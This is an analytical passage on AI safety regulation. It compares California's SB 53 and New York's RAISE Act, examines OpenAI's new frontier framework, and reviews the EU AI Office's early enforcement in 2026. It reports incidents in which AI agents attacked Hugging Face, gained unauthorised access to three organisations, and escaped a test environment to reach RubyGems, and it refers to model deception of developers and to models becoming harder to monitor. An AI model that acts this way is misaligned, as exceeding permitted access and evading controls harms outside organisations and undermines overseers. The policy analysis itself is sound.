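New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is now similar. The version the legislature passed would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated to remove the prohibition and reduce the penalties.

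| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

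These penalties are tiny for a frontier developer. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. In the earlier example, releasing a model three weeks early brought in about €115 million, so even a certain and immediate penalty of $1 million would not deter the early release. If the two laws change what companies do, it will probably be for other reasons. A lawsuit can make internal documents public, and an engineer who sees managers ignoring the framework now has some legal protection for reporting it.

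SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that it had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on much older laws instead.

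#### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required. It was the first model whose cybersecurity capability OpenAI had rated "High". The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged the company to guard against the model misbehaving as well as people misusing it.

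OpenAI replied that the duty applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. This problem is predictable when a law makes companies follow rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI knows what it meant by the rule better than any prosecutor does, and it can rewrite the rule for the next model. SB 53 requires only that it publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

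#### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state regulation of AI development.

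An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the main threats to state laws come from Congress and the courts. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That probably makes Congress less likely to override state laws without replacing them. Congress could still replace SB 53 and RAISE with a federal law that imposes its own duties, and developers might prefer that to complying with several different state laws.

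### Whether penalties weaken the promises

If a state can penalise a company for breaking its own policy, the company has a reason to promise less. OpenAI is the best test of this so far because it now has two frameworks. It last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. In May 2026 it published a second, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the newer one "watered-down".

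| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches "critical" capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such duty |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee | Not assigned to that group |
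| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Largely not covered |

These differences are what we would expect if the worry were right. Stopping development would be the most expensive promise to keep, and a prosecutor could easily check whether OpenAI had hired outside evaluators. The timing is also suggestive, since three months earlier the Midas Project had tried to use SB 53 to enforce the fuller framework. OpenAI may have wanted one document organised around the requirements of two laws, but that wouldn't explain why it left out the duty to stop.

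OpenAI has not abandoned its Preparedness Framework, and Not For Private Gain cites the August slowdown over Astra as a sign that it is still in effect. But the framework describes no safeguards for a critical model, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. The company chose safeguards for Astra as the need arose and has promised to update the framework.

Anthropic had already divided its promises in a similar way. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law. Two months later it weakened the voluntary policy, mainly because of its competitors. No regulator had threatened a penalty under that policy. OpenAI had also loosened its promises before any penalty applied. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows the company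 to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition was already weakening safety promises before the law gave companies another reason to weaken them.

Having two documents may be better than having one. If OpenAI had kept a single framework, its lawyers might have removed the ambitious parts, and the public would have lost a standard by which to judge the company. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what a large developer says about managing catastrophic risk in general, so a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could still face a penalty, though it would owe nothing for openly dropping the policy.

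A legislature can limit this kind of dilution by setting a framework's minimum content in law. The EU has gone further than California in doing this.

### How the EU AI Act combines promises and fines

The AI Act places duties directly on the providers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

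The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties.

The Commission's AI Office can use the following powers. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes how they all became available on 2 August 2026.

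| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must explain why it needs them and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and demand access, including to source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a company comply or reduce a risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To require the company to reduce a systemic risk, it needs a serious, substantiated concern from an evaluation |
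| 93 | Make a company's offered commitments binding and close the matter | The commitments must address a systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

The Commission can start with a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the company, before it requests information, asks for access to a model or demands changes. A company may find this a good moment to negotiate, because the Commission has not yet committed to a finding.

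The Commission doesn't have to go through every step before it imposes a fine. It can fine a company for refusing a request for information, giving a misleading answer, blocking an evaluation or ignoring a demand under Article 93 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In practice, the first request is fairly gentle. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

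The €600 million maximum in the earlier example is several hundred times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The €15 million alternative sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

#### Commitments under Article 93

Commitments under Article 93 of the AI Act closely resemble those under Article 9 of the EU's competition regulation. But unlike the competition procedure, Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to publish an offer for comment, so rivals and researchers may have no chance to point out loopholes. In Apple's payment case, such comments led the company to improve its offer.

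Unlike the competition regulation, Article 101 also doesn't list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission might be able to treat one as a breach of the Act or of a demand under Article 93, but a company could contest this. The Commission might then also have to prove that the model was dangerous, whereas against Microsoft it only had to prove a broken promise.

Promises can also affect the size of a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, and any commitments the company has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Under its guidelines, signing the code may count as a mitigating factor. This gives companies a reason to sign, but a large discount for signing alone would lower the expected penalty for a company that then ignored the code. A sensible Commission would give the discount only for promises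 the company had kept, and might treat a broken promise as evidence of negligence.

### The first four months of enforcement

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sent its first requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson said it could recall models "in extreme cases" |
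| October | OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents |
| By late November | The Commission had put more questions to both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

Most of the August requests, which went to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these "simple" requests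 were not as simple as their title suggested. He found the Commission very cooperative until its enforcement powers began.

The October requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent them after deciding that the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient. The office later asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

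By early December, the Commission had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic or made any commitments from them binding. It said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

#### Complaints that the Commission is too slow

Critics want the Commission to move faster. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, called information requests necessary but not sufficient. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the AI Office to have more political backing, staff and expertise. Several civil society groups pointed out in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

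Staffing limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Ireland's data protection regulator has about eight times as many, though it covers far more companies. The unit also faces a growing number of incidents. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of more than 300 cases of AI "out of control" in July alone. Most were presumably minor.

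This is quick, however, compared with the Commission's competition cases. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI in December, it will have acted within five months of the Hugging Face attack and of gaining its powers. But AI developers move even faster. OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days after the AI Office sent its first questions.

#### An incident that OpenAI did not report

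The Commission already has one fairly simple case it could pursue. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. A missing report is much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, because the Commission does not need to judge how dangerous the model was.

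Timing would still complicate a fine, because OpenAI already had the duty to report in May but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The Commission would probably have to argue that the failure continued after that date. Even a small fine could be useful, because it would show every developer that the Commission enforces the reporting duty. If the Commission takes no action over the omission, other developers may conclude that reporting an incident brings more trouble than keeping quiet.

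#### Whether the Act covers models in testing

A larger legal dispute is whether the Act covers the incidents themselves. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the models that attacked other organisations were still being tested. The Commission says that a provider's duty to reduce systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

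Legal experts disagree about how the Act applies to unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is a product law, built around concepts such as placing something on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might also argue that a company's poor containment of an experimental model is evidence that it manages risk poorly for the models it already sells in Europe.

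The Commission's interpretation makes practical sense because the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and a law that applied only after release would not cover them. But a court may read the exemption literally, and the companies know that. In Gautier and Petit's model, a regulator with a weak case in court gets weak offers from the companies it pursues.

A recall, the Commission's strongest threat, also has limited use here. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. But a company can't recall a model it never put on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the offending model and now used another. He suggested that regulators could restrict models' access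 to the internet until the company had fixed the safety problem.

A commitment could include rules for testing unreleased models, and it might be easier to obtain than an order. If the courts extend the reasoning of the Alrosa ruling to Article 93, OpenAI or Anthropic could agree to such rules without the Commission first having to establish that the Act covers unreleased models.
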